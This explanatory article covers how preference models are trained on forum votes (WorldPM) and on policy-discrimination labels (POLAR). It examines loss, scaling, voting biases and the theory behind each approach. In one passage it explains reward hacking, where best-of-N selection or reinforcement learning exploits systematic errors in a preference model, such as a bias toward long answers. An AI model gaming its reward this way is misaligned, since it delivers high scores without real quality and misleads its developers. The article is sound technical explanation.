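# Scaling preference models on forum votes and other weak labels

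## What is a preference model, and why train one on weak labels?

A preference model is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Much of the literature calls it a reward model. Developers need these scores because, after its initial training, a language model only continues text in plausible ways, and a plausible answer can still be unhelpful or wrong. They can use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train the language model to produce answers that score well. When the scores are based on human judgements, this training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

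Collecting those judgements is the bottleneck, because the standard method pays people to choose between two answers to the same prompt, many thousands of times. In 2025 two research groups did most of the training on weak labels instead. Weak labels are by-products of some other activity, such as the votes forum visitors cast on each other's answers, or records of which language model wrote a text. Because nobody commissioned these labels as judgements of quality, they are cheap and plentiful, but it is also unclear what a model learns from them.

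### From a language model to a score

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that converts its internal state into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to turn such a model into a preference model. Engineers replace the final layer with a linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state at the last token. By then the network has processed the whole prompt and answer, so this state can hold information about both. The other layers keep their weights at the start of training, so the preference model starts with what the language model learned about grammar, facts and code.

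The largest model from that study is *WorldPM-72B*, from Alibaba's Qwen language-model team. Its public page includes an example in which the model scores two answers to a request for tips for better sleep. One answer lists three sensible habits and gets 0.63. The other, written in lower case with a "lol", suggests going to bed earlier or taking pills and gets −1.64.

These scores have no unit and no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because the training rule depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The only information in the two sleep answers' scores is therefore that the second is 2.27 below the first.

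### The Bradley-Terry loss and its floor

The rule that turns a difference into a probability goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons. For two answers A and B with scores s(A) and s(B),

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability rises towards 1 as the gap widens. In training, the model scores both answers in a pair, and the formula uses those scores to calculate the probability of the answer labelled as the winner. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over many pairs.

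Suppose the first answer scores 1.2 and the second 0.2. The gap is 1, so the first answer has probability 0.731 of being preferred. If the first answer is labeled better, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the second is labeled better, the loss is −ln 0.269 = 1.313. For any pair, the difference between these two losses equals the gap in scores, so a wider gap adds more loss when the label disagrees with the model. As a baseline, a model that always scores both answers equally has a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 on each pair.

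Loss therefore measures something different from accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the labelled winner has the higher score. If two models are both right on 75% of pairs, one that always leaves a gap of 1 between the scores has an average loss of 0.563, while one that always leaves a gap of 3 has an average loss of 0.799, which is worse than guessing. A rising loss can mean that a model ranks pairs less accurately, or only that it has become overconfident on a kind of pair it often gets wrong. Researchers compute test loss in the same way, on pairs they kept out of training. Those pairs may come from the same source as the training data or from a different one, and a low loss on the training source does not guarantee a low loss elsewhere.

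Even a perfect model cannot bring the loss to zero if some labels are unpredictable. Suppose one answer in each pair is plainly better, but 10% of the labels are flipped at random. The best a model can do is give the better answer a probability of 0.9, which takes a score gap of 2.20. Its loss is then 0.105 on the correctly labeled pairs and 2.303 on the flipped ones, or about 0.325 on average. This lowest attainable loss is called the noise floor, and it rises to about 0.500 when 20% of labels are flipped. With 10% flipped, a more confident model with a score gap of 5 has a higher average loss, 0.507.

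A loss of 0.5 can't be interpreted by itself. It could come from a mediocre model on clean labels or a perfect model on labels that are wrong a fifth of the time. For votes and other weak labels, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss in advance, so any extrapolation of a loss curve is uncertain.

### Putting the score to work

The simplest use of a preference model is best-of-N sampling. A language model, called the policy, generates N candidate answers to a prompt, and the system outputs the one the preference model scores highest. This leaves the policy unchanged. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this method performed about as well as RLHF while avoiding the instability of reinforcement learning. However, the system has to generate N answers for each one it delivers, and in one of their tests N is 256.

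Reinforcement learning uses the preference model's scores to update the policy's weights. WorldPM uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and the preference model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 average 0.4 and become roughly 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Training makes the answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, keeps the policy from drifting too far.

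Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both favour answers that the preference model scores highly, even when those scores are undeserved. If the model overrates long answers, best-of-N will tend to select them and reinforcement learning will train the policy to write them. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is one reason the quality of the preference model matters more than its average accuracy might suggest, since optimisation can exploit even a small systematic error.

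### Why good comparisons are scarce

Curated preferences are comparisons collected or filtered to train preference models. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe three problems with human-labeled preferences of this kind. Annotators apply different standards, which makes the labels biased and inconsistent. Large, high-quality datasets take a lot of money and time to collect. Models trained on them often extrapolate poorly to prompts unlike the ones the annotators saw.

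For maths problems and code, a program can often replace the human annotator by checking the result against a known answer or a set of rules, but no such program exists for translations or short stories. A strong language model can judge these open-ended cases, but Dou and colleagues object that the reward then takes on the judging model's biases.

Forum votes can supply far more comparisons than annotators do. HelpSteer2, a carefully built collection labeled by trained annotators, has about 7,000 comparisons. Dou and colleagues had company staff rank three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts, a large effort for the field. WorldPM drew about 15 million pairs from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, or about 100 for every prompt in the staff-ranked set and 2,000 for every comparison in HelpSteer2.

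### The first attempt with forum votes

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had already proposed using forums this way in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They compared several training objectives and found that ranked preference modelling, in which a model learns to order answers by quality, did much better than imitating good answers and often improved faster with model size. Learning only to distinguish good from bad did about as well as imitation. They then added a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary language-model training and training on the small human dataset. This was meant to improve sample efficiency, the accuracy gained from each costly human comparison.

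According to Wang and colleagues, the extra training stage on public forum data such as StackExchange made small-scale fine-tuning more sample-efficient, and the benefit carried over to different fine-tuning datasets. They also credit the 2021 paper with finding that binary modelling beats rank modelling at this stage. But ranking did much better in the comparison of objectives, which suggests that the better objective for the final task need not be the better preparation for it.

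The next year, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) pursued the 2021 paper's goal of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant by collecting human preference data and applying preference modelling and RLHF. Like both later studies, it used a large preference pre-training stage on weak labels, followed by a smaller preference fine-tuning stage on curated comparisons.

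According to Wang and colleagues, the 2021 experiments used only about 5,000 human preference samples, and the test pairs came from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, because little else existed at the time. Askell and colleagues had studied whether forum votes help a model make better use of human comparisons, but not what happens as the pre-training stage grows or whether a model trained only on votes would judge unrelated material well.

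Qwen argues on its model page that a preference model can learn from forum votes even though each pair gives only a binary label and the votes are noisy. It reasons that a network must learn the rules of language to predict nearly every next word, and that to predict 90% of preference labels, it must similarly learn something general about what people prefer. Qwen also argues that forum labels are real human choices with an underlying logic, which a strong model can discover even where no individual reader could. On this view, supervision doesn't have to be dense or precise as long as it is "reasonable and challenging".

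Information theory supports part of this argument. A clean label on an evenly matched pair carries one bit. Randomly flipping 10% of labels cuts that to 0.53 bits, and flipping 20% cuts it to 0.28. At the 20% rate, three or four noisy pairs carry roughly as much information as one clean pair, so noisy pairs are the better source if they are a thousand times more plentiful. But this calculation covers only random error. If voters favor long or early answers, ten times as many votes will teach the model that bias more thoroughly. The 90% figure in Qwen's argument also assumes that labels are at least 90% predictable, which the argument doesn't establish for forum votes.

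### What it would mean for loss to scale

The question Askell and colleagues left open has a standard form, borrowed from language modelling. There, Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in computation. A power law is a relation

L = bX^a,

where L is the loss, X is the quantity that grows, and b and a are constants, with a negative when the loss falls. Its defining property is that multiplying X by a fixed factor always multiplies L by a fixed factor. If one doubling of the data takes the loss from 0.600 to 0.540, a cut of 10%, the next doublings take it to 0.486, 0.437 and 0.394. The exponent a is then about −0.15.

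A power law is a straight line with slope a on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal factors on both axes. On semi-log axes, with only X on a logarithmic scale, it is a curve that gradually flattens, because each doubling of X reduces the loss by a smaller amount (0.060, then 0.054, then 0.049). Over a short range, that curve looks almost straight. A straight line on semi-log axes is a different relation, in which every doubling of X reduces the loss by the same amount, so the loss would eventually fall below zero.

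A pure power law cannot continue forever either, at least where labels are noisy. In the example, the loss would reach 0.319 after the sixth doubling. If a tenth of the labels were flipped at random, no model could get below 0.325, so the loss would have to depart from the power law before then.

### WorldPM and POLAR

WorldPM comes from the Qwen team and Fudan University. Wang and colleagues turned StackExchange votes into about 15 million pairs, each with a higher-voted and a lower-voted answer to the same question. They trained Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They then tracked the loss on tests unrelated to StackExchange and fine-tuned the resulting models on curated preferences.

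Dou and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University pre-trained POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning) on labels that record whether two answers came from the same language model, not which answer is better. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 0.94 trillion tokens of generated text and a 7-billion-parameter model on 3.6 trillion, then fine-tuned both on the 150,000 human-ranked examples. The finished model scores a candidate answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which is an example of the behaviour the developer wants.

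### The tests and their judges

A claim that a preference model has improved is only as reliable as the test's definition of the right answer, and common test collections define it very differently. Wang and colleagues sort their tests into three groups. Adversarial tests measure whether the model spots planted flaws, objective tests whether it picks the verifiably correct answer, and subjective tests whether it agrees with human or AI opinion.

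| Collection and part | Who or what decides the right answer | Test group |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, chose the answer they liked, without strict control | Subjective |
| PPE, correctness | Known answers to knowledge, maths, coding and instruction-following tasks | Objective |
| RMB, helpfulness | GPT-4 as main judge, with human verification | Subjective |
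| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | The test's builders, who gave the losing answer a subtle flaw | Adversarial |
| RM-Bench, chat | The test's builders, who inserted factual errors | Adversarial |
| RM-Bench, code and maths | Known answers | Objective |
| OffsetBias | The test's builders, who made polished answers that are off-topic or wrong | Adversarial |
| HelpSteer2 | Several trained human annotators per item, with a check for consensus | Subjective |

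RMB, RewardBench and RM-Bench also have safety parts, which fall outside the three groups. RewardBench also has parts for ordinary chat and reasoning, which the WorldPM team counts as subjective and objective, respectively, when it tests fine-tuned models. The subjective group is the most mixed. It combines judgments from casual website visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4, and there is no particular reason why these three should judge answers by the same standards.

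Tests with known answers can also be flawed. The WorldPM team noticed erratic results on MBPP-Plus, the coding portion of PPE, and checked whether correct and incorrect answers differed in length. Among the samples from Claude 3 Haiku, one of the four contributing models, the correlation between correctness and length was about −0.6, so the shorter answer was usually correct. A scorer that favored short answers would have done well on these samples without understanding any code, so the team removed them from the test set.

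## How do forum votes become training pairs, and what do they record?

StackExchange is a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming and mathematics to cooking. Visitors can vote each reply up or down, and the person who asked can accept one reply, which usually means it helped. To build WorldPM's training set, Wang and colleagues scored each reply as its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one point if the asker accepted it. They then drew two replies to the same post at random, provided the scores differed, and labelled the higher-scored one the winner. The post serves as the prompt.

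Suppose someone asks how to free a rusted bolt and gets three replies.

| Reply | Posted | Upvotes | Downvotes | Accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within an hour | 7 | 1 | No | 6 |
| B | The next day | 6 | 0 | Yes | 7 |
| C | Three weeks later | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |

This post can supply three pairs: B beats A, B beats C, and A beats C. Without the extra point, A and B would tie at 6 and could not form a pair, so B beats A only because of the asker's click. The label records only which answer scored higher, so B's one-point win over A counts as much in training as its seven-point win over C.

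A post can supply a pair only if it has at least two replies with different scores, which rules out much of the forum. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues found in *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) that about 10% of questions across 250 StackExchange communities had no answer and 42% had only one. The WorldPM team likewise found that most posts had a single reply and many replies had no upvotes. The 15 million pairs that remain total about 30 billion tokens, or some 2,000 per pair. They over-represent questions that interested people enough to write several replies and vote on them.

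The team's published examples illustrate what the labels contain. In one, the question is whether every continuous function on the rationals extends to a continuous function on the reals. The winning answer, with 16 votes, gives a counterexample, while the losing answer, with 6, opens with "Yes" and then states a condition under which an extension exists. Under a physics question, a short, direct reply with 4 votes beats a long one with none, which digresses into tidal locking and ends with an apology for the writer's English. In a third pair, both answers give sensible advice on starting out as a freelance web developer. One has 11 votes and the other 8, and it is hard to say what the three-vote difference records.

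### StackExchange against Reddit and Quora

Wang and colleagues chose StackExchange after comparing it with the discussion site Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora. They took 800,000 pairs from each site and trained a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each set. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which each model preferred the right answer, where guessing would give 50%. It also includes a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics site, and ArmoRM, an existing public preference model with 8 billion parameters.

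| Test | StackExchange | StackExchange, mathematics only | Quora | Reddit | ArmoRM, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 75.4 |

StackExchange votes do better than Reddit or Quora votes on every test. They also beat ArmoRM on two of the five, although the voters were judging forum posts and the tests cover answers to chatbot prompts. Reddit and Quora are harder to rank. Reddit votes barely help predict what Chatbot Arena users like, but they do 8 points better than Quora votes on RewardBench.

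The sites' rules probably explain some of this. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) studied voting on StackExchange rather than Reddit, partly because StackExchange's incentives reward a correct answer more than a lively discussion. StackExchange also removes posts that are too subjective or argumentative. Dev and colleagues cite earlier work that found most Reddit users do not read the articles they vote on. But the forums differ in subject matter and writing as well as in voting, and the trial does not separate these causes.

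A second trial measured how well votes from one source predict labels from another. The team trained separate models on StackExchange, Reddit, Quora and HelpSteer2, then tested each on the other three. Among the forum models, the StackExchange one generalised best.

Models trained only on votes on mathematical answers are nearly as accurate as models trained on votes from the whole network, with no test differing by more than 2.5 points. Models trained only on Stack Overflow, the programming site, or only on the remaining sites also have similar accuracy. Oversampling rare programming topics to make the Stack Overflow data more varied changed no result by more than 1.5 points. The researchers conclude that human preferences don't depend on the subject.

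The same numbers may show only that mathematics voters reward general properties of a reply, such as staying on topic, giving reasons or being longer, and that these are enough to do well on the benchmarks. Work on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a collection of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, found much less transfer. Its creators warn that a model fine-tuned on votes from a cooking forum will do poorly at predicting votes on a car-repair forum. Their model, FLAN-T5, was older and smaller, and it had to predict another community's votes, which depend on local knowledge and taste. Both results can hold if votes reflect both general properties and local preferences, and only the general part transfers.

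### Does the size of the win matter?

A single visitor can decide which reply wins when the margin is one vote. Suppose two replies are equally good and ten people each upvote one of them at random. The votes will split unevenly 75% of the time, and the pair will then enter the training data with a meaningless label. The margin will be six or more votes only 11% of the time. So if voters decide independently, pairs with large margins should have more reliable labels.

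To see whether this matters in practice, Wang and colleagues sorted StackExchange pairs by margin and trained a model on each group.

| Test | Margin of 1–2 votes | 3–5 votes | 6–10 votes | 11 or more votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| PPE, correctness | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |
| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| RewardBench | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
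| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

Results on two benchmarks suggest that the margin affects accuracy, although the team concludes that it has no effect. On RewardBench, accuracy is 79.9% with the narrowest margins and between 84.2% and 85.5% with the others. On RM-Bench, it falls steadily as the margin grows, from 75.2% to 71.1%. Both gaps are wider than any the team found between topics.

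The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for these models, so we can't tell exactly how much of this is chance, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea. Enlarging the StackExchange sample from 800,000 pairs to 2 million changed the five results by between −1.1 and +1.5 points, and only RMB got worse. Differences of about a point therefore mean little, but a gap of more than 5 points is probably real.

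The gains and losses nearly cancel, with the four groups averaging 70.3, 71.3, 71.3 and 70.7 over the five tests. These averages support the team's decision to keep pairs of every margin, but they don't show that the margin makes no difference, since the model seems to learn somewhat different things from narrow and wide wins.

SHP's creators, by contrast, recommend keeping only pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score. They report that a model trained on this smaller set predicts cooking-forum votes more accurately on test pairs with a score ratio below 3.5. They also capped the number of pairs per post at five in the same run, so the ratio filter may not explain all of the improvement. Their filter uses the ratio between scores, while WorldPM uses the difference, and the two can rank pairs differently. A win by 44 votes to 40 has a larger margin than a win by 4 to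 2, but its ratio is only 1.1 rather than 2. Because SHP's test labels are themselves votes, a model that predicts them better is not necessarily a better judge of chatbot answers.

### Filtering out votes that look wrong

The WorldPM researchers initially assumed that forum votes were noisy, so they tried to filter out the noise. They scored each pair with Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, an existing preference model about ten times the size of the one they were training, and dropped every pair in which it scored the losing reply higher.

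On Quora, this filter raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4%, RM-Bench from 60.9% to 74.4% and RMB from 66.1% to 76.1%. That brought Quora roughly level with unfiltered StackExchange. On StackExchange, the same filter raised RewardBench only from 84.4% to 84.9%, and the largest gain on any test was 2.0 points. The team then repeated the experiment with 2 million StackExchange pairs and a second filtering model, Athene-70B-RM. Even when they kept only the pairs whose labels matched both models' scores, the largest gain was 2.3 points and RewardBench accuracy fell slightly.

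They attribute the contrast to StackExchange's stricter quality control, which makes its votes more reliable even before filtering. That is plausible, since removing the votes that disagree with a strong preference model won't do much if most already agree with it. The share of pairs the filter removed from each forum would show this agreement more directly, but the paper doesn't give it.

Besides removing mistakes, the filter transfers the filtering model's judgements to the data. If everyone on a forum voted by tossing a coin, about half of the labels would match that model's scores, and the filter would keep only those. A new model trained on them would learn a great deal, because the remaining labels would reproduce the filtering model's judgements perfectly, even though the voters had contributed nothing. Some of Quora's improvement may have come about this way, with the forum mainly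 supplying text for the larger model to label.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on the discarded pairs alone. The model trained on pairs where the filtering model disagreed most strongly with the voters scored 15.8% on RewardBench. This is far below chance, so the new model had learned to prefer the wrong answer quite consistently. Reversing its choices would give 84.2%, about the same as a model trained on the pairs that passed the filter. The researchers take this as evidence against treating the discarded votes as noise. They prefer to treat them as genuine human preferences that appear to conflict, and to let the model find what they have in common.

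But a forum where votes were decided by coin toss would produce the same result. Even when labels are random, the ones that contradict the filtering model are exactly its judgements reversed, so a model trained on them would learn the reversed judgements. The experiment does show that filtering passes on the filter's own standards, which is why the team left the WorldPM data unfiltered. It doesn't show whether the voters who disagreed with the filter had good reasons.

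A more direct test is to ask people for their opinion without showing them the votes. Dev and colleagues describe a study that did this through an online game called GuessTheKarma, which collected independent judgements on 400 pairs of images from Reddit. The images' Reddit scores were poor predictors of what players preferred. Images differ greatly from technical answers, but the result suggests that a score can reflect much besides people's opinion of the item.

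### What else moves a vote

StackExchange shows each reply with its current score and its author's reputation and badges, and by default it lists the highest-scored replies first. Each of these can affect later votes.

The best-known experiment on visible scores is "Social Influence Bias", published in 2013 by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor. They voted on comments as soon as users posted them, then tracked the ratings. One of SHP's maintainers, replying to a question titled *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, cites the study for a herding effect as large as 25% to 32%. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), which describes a similar experiment on Reddit, points out that the site in the 2013 study ranked comments by time alone. Early votes there could not move a comment up the page, but on StackExchange they can, which brings a reply more readers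 as well as a higher visible score.

Herding also changes what a large margin means. In the example of two equally good replies, each of the ten voters might instead choose a reply with probability proportional to its votes so far plus one. This is a simple case of the Pólya urn, which several earlier studies of online voting used. Every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is then equally likely, so the chance of a margin of six or more rises from 11% to 55%. Real voters surely follow the crowd less closely, but the example shows why keeping only decisive wins removes much of the random noise and very little of the herding. This may be one reason why wide margins did not clearly help WorldPM.

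An answer's position on the page also affects whether people choose it. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) reports an experiment in which moving an answer up one place could almost double the chance that people chose it, depending on how many answers they could see. People favoured the answers they saw first when shown eight in random order, but tended to pick the last when shown only two.

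The effect of an author's standing on votes is harder to measure, because respected authors may write better replies. Dev and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a quantity that affects the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Theirs was the popularity of the questions an author had previously answered. Someone who happened to answer widely read questions will have more badges than an equally able author who answered obscure ones. The method uses only the differences in badges that this luck predicts, and tests whether votes on the author's next reply vary with them.

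On the English, mathematics and Super User (computing) sites, gold badges had a large effect on votes, silver badges a moderate one and bronze badges a small one. The reputation score had little effect. The estimated effect of gold badges was 1.6 to 2.2 times what an ordinary regression gave. These results depend on the assumption, which the data can't confirm, that past popularity affects new votes only through the author's standing. The assumption could fail if authors who seek out popular questions are also good at writing what voters like.

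The same study estimated the effects of early votes and page position together, using how soon each reply arrived and its order of arrival as instruments. Ordinary regression had overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, because a good reply attracts votes both early and late. It had also understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) objects that this approach can't really separate the two effects, because replies with more votes also sit higher on the page. For training pairs, the size of each effect matters less than their combined size, because both favour whichever reply takes an early lead.

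Burghardt and colleagues used 23 million votes to find which attributes best predict the reply a voter will choose. Two of the best predictors were the reply's position on the page and its share of all the words there, which determines how much of the screen it fills. These cues predicted votes better as the number of replies grew, perhaps because people stop reading every reply carefully, or because late voters differ from early ones.

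Acceptance by the asker was the third strong cue. Voters were more likely to choose a reply after the asker had accepted it than before, even though its text had not changed. The asker therefore affects the score by more than the single point WorldPM adds for acceptance. In the rusted-bolt example, some of B's six upvotes may have come from people who saw the asker's tick and trusted it.

WorldPM's input is only the text of the post and the reply, so it doesn't include badges, early votes or page position. Where these cues are unrelated to how a reply reads, they only add random error, which more pairs can outweigh. The danger comes from influences that are reflected in the text, such as a reply's share of the words, which the model can detect as length. Authors with gold badges may also write in similar styles, and a model could learn to favour those styles whether or not the content is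 good.

### Correcting for when a reply arrived

Older replies have had more time to collect votes. In the rusted-bolt example, C may have lost only because hardly anyone visited the page after the third week. Burghardt and colleagues found that a reply's age and order of arrival had little influence on which reply a voter picked. But WorldPM compares vote totals, and Burghardt and colleagues note that older replies still accumulate more votes over time.

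To guard against this, SHP includes a pair only if the higher-scored comment is also the newer one, because an older comment could have won through exposure alone. For the bolt question, this rule would keep B's win over A and discard both of C's losses. But the asker's acceptance decided B's win over A, so controlling for time still leaves other influences in place.

SHP's creators acknowledge that when a newer comment overtakes an older one, it must have overcome the disadvantage of being posted later, but it then benefits from the same visibility and herding. They trust the resulting label to identify the preferred comment, but warn that early voters have more influence than late ones and that a model trained on such labels may not match the preferences of people who vote independently.

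The rule also has drawbacks. Burghardt and colleagues cite a finding that early answers on Stack Overflow tend to come from more reputable users, so some of the early winners that the rule discards deserved to win. Every winner it keeps was posted after the reply it beat. People who reply late can read the earlier replies and correct or extend them, and a model might learn to reward signs that they did.

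WorldPM has no such timing rule; Wang and colleagues select pairs by score alone and describe no adjustment for when replies were posted. Posting times are available in StackExchange's public archive and in the StackExchange section of Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, the successor to SHP. Training one model on pairs that satisfy the timing rule and another on an equal number that don't would show how much reply age affects what WorldPM learns.

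## How does telling language models apart produce a reward?

Unlike forum votes, which reflect readers' opinions of answers, POLAR's pre-training labels record only which texts came from the same language model. Dou and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) argue that a model trained to recognise when texts share a source learns to measure how similar two policies are. A developer who has examples of the desired behaviour can then use similarity to those examples as a reward.

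### One triple and its loss

Each training example begins with a prefix, usually the opening of an existing document. Policy A continues it twice, and a different policy, B, continues it once. One of A's continuations serves as the reference answer, and the preference model scores the other two against it. The model should score A's remaining continuation higher than B's.

An ordinary preference model reads one answer at a time, but this task requires two. Dou and colleagues join the pieces into a single sequence: the prompt, the reference, a dividing marker, the prompt again, the candidate and an end marker. A linear layer turns the internal state at the end marker into a score, r(p, reference, candidate), where p is the prompt. The pre-training loss for one triple is

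L = −ln σ(r(p, A1, A2) − r(p, A1, B1)).

A1 and A2 are the continuations from policy A, B1 is the one from policy B, and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a score gap into a probability. The loss is the usual one, except that the "winner" is the text from the same policy as the reference.

Suppose the prefix is "To free a rusted bolt," and policy A continues it with "soak it in penetrating oil overnight" and "heat the nut, then turn it slowly". Policy B continues it with "there are many methods, and the best one depends on your situation". With A's first continuation as the reference, the model scores A's second continuation at 1.4 and B's at 0.2. The gap of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.769 for the correct match, so the loss is 0.263.

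In another triple, policy B may supply both the reference and the matching text, which makes A's terse advice the wrong choice. Dou and colleagues pick the two policies at random for each prefix, so a scorer that ignored the reference and favoured good writing or long answers would be right only half the time. Forum votes don't guard against such a scorer. All three texts also continue the same prefix, so matching the topic helps little. Any trait that persists across a policy's outputs does help, such as accuracy, fluency or a habit of writing lists.

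The researchers deliberately left quality out of this stage. They point out that a criterion for ranking answers often has an opposite that reverses the order. One developer may want brief answers and another thorough ones, and nobody could list every such criterion in advance. A model that measures resemblance could serve both developers, who would only have to supply different references.

### From a reward to a ratio of probabilities

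The theoretical case for POLAR starts from a known result about reinforcement learning with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. A policy π gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_init),

where E is the average, π_init is the initial policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, draw on earlier work to write down the policy that solves this problem exactly:

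π*(y|x) = π_init(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The solution multiplies each answer's initial probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Here is the calculation for a prompt with three possible answers and β = 1.

| Answer | Initial probability | Reward | Initial probability × e^reward | Optimal probability | ln(optimal ÷ initial) |
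|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_init(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

In every row of the table, the reward is higher than the log ratio in the last column by ln Z, which is 1.027. This term depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it can't change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards that differ only by such a term also lead to the same optimal policy.

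A developer can also use the equation in reverse, choosing a target policy and then calculating the reward that would lead to it, provided the initial policy gives some probability to every answer the target can produce. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the log ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy itself on human comparisons, so they don't need a separate preference model. Dou and colleagues keep the separate model and use the equation to reinterpret what it measures.

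Dou and colleagues then average the log ratio over the answers the target policy produces. In the example, the average is 0.179 × (−1.027) + 0.292 × (−0.027) + 0.529 × 0.973 = 0.323. This is the KL divergence between the target and the initial policy, and it would be zero if the two were identical. The reward is therefore related to a distance between policies, so they conclude that a model that measures how far a policy is from the target can provide the reward.

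### Where the derivation stops

The algebra is correct up to the average reward, but it doesn't lead to POLAR's pre-training loss. In the equation, the average reward grows as the target moves further from the initial policy, whereas POLAR's score should be highest when the candidate and the reference come from the same policy. The paper defines the divergence between two policies as the average score, then states that a smaller difference gives a larger reward. These statements are consistent only with a change of sign, which the derivation doesn't include.

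The log ratio and POLAR's score also depend on different inputs. The log ratio depends on the initial policy. Answer 2 has a ratio near zero only because the initial policy already gave it about the same probability as the target policy does. POLAR's input is a prompt, a reference and a candidate, so it has no information about the policy a developer is training. The reference is a single answer from the target policy, so it provides very little information about the probabilities of all the others.

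An ideal scorer for POLAR's training task would compute roughly the ratio between the candidate's probability under the policies that might have written the reference and its probability under the other policies in the pool. The score is therefore a learned similarity between two texts, calibrated against the models the researchers collected. Using it as a reward is a reasonable design choice, but experiments have to show that it works.

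To estimate the actual log ratio, researchers need a classifier for one particular pair of policies. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, describe how this works. The classifier learns to tell demonstrations of the desired behaviour from the current policy's own answers. If it learns this perfectly, its output for an answer is

D = target probability / (target probability + current probability),

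and ln D − ln(1 − D) is the log ratio. For Answer 3, D is 0.529 / 0.729 = 0.726, which gives 0.973, as in the table. But the policy changes during training, so the classifier needs repeated updates, and Sun and van der Schaar note that this kind of adversarial training is unstable and expensive. POLAR's weights stay fixed while the policy trains, and the same weights serve for any target a developer can illustrate with a reference.

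A classifier can also separate two policies well but be of little use for choosing between answers from one of them. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish answers by GPT-5.1, their source of demonstrations, from answers by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, with one classifier for answers addressed to adults and another for those addressed to children. Given a random answer from each model, the classifiers ranked GPT-5.1's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children.

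The researchers then had GPT-OSS-20B write 16 answers to each prompt and compared the classifier's top choice with a random alternative. An AI judge preferred the top choice in only 58.2% of non-tied cases. The figure for adults was 54.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too alike for selection to help much. Their classifiers used only eight features, such as length and helpfulness ratings, so the result may not apply to a large network like POLAR. But POLAR faces the same difficulty, because reinforcement learning also depends on comparing answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt.

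### 3.6 trillion tokens of generated text

POLAR-7B's pre-training data contains 3.60 trillion tokens of generated text, 120 times the size of WorldPM's forum data. Dou and colleagues limited each continuation to 4,096 tokens, so a triple contains at most 12,288 tokens and the dataset must hold at least 290 million triples.

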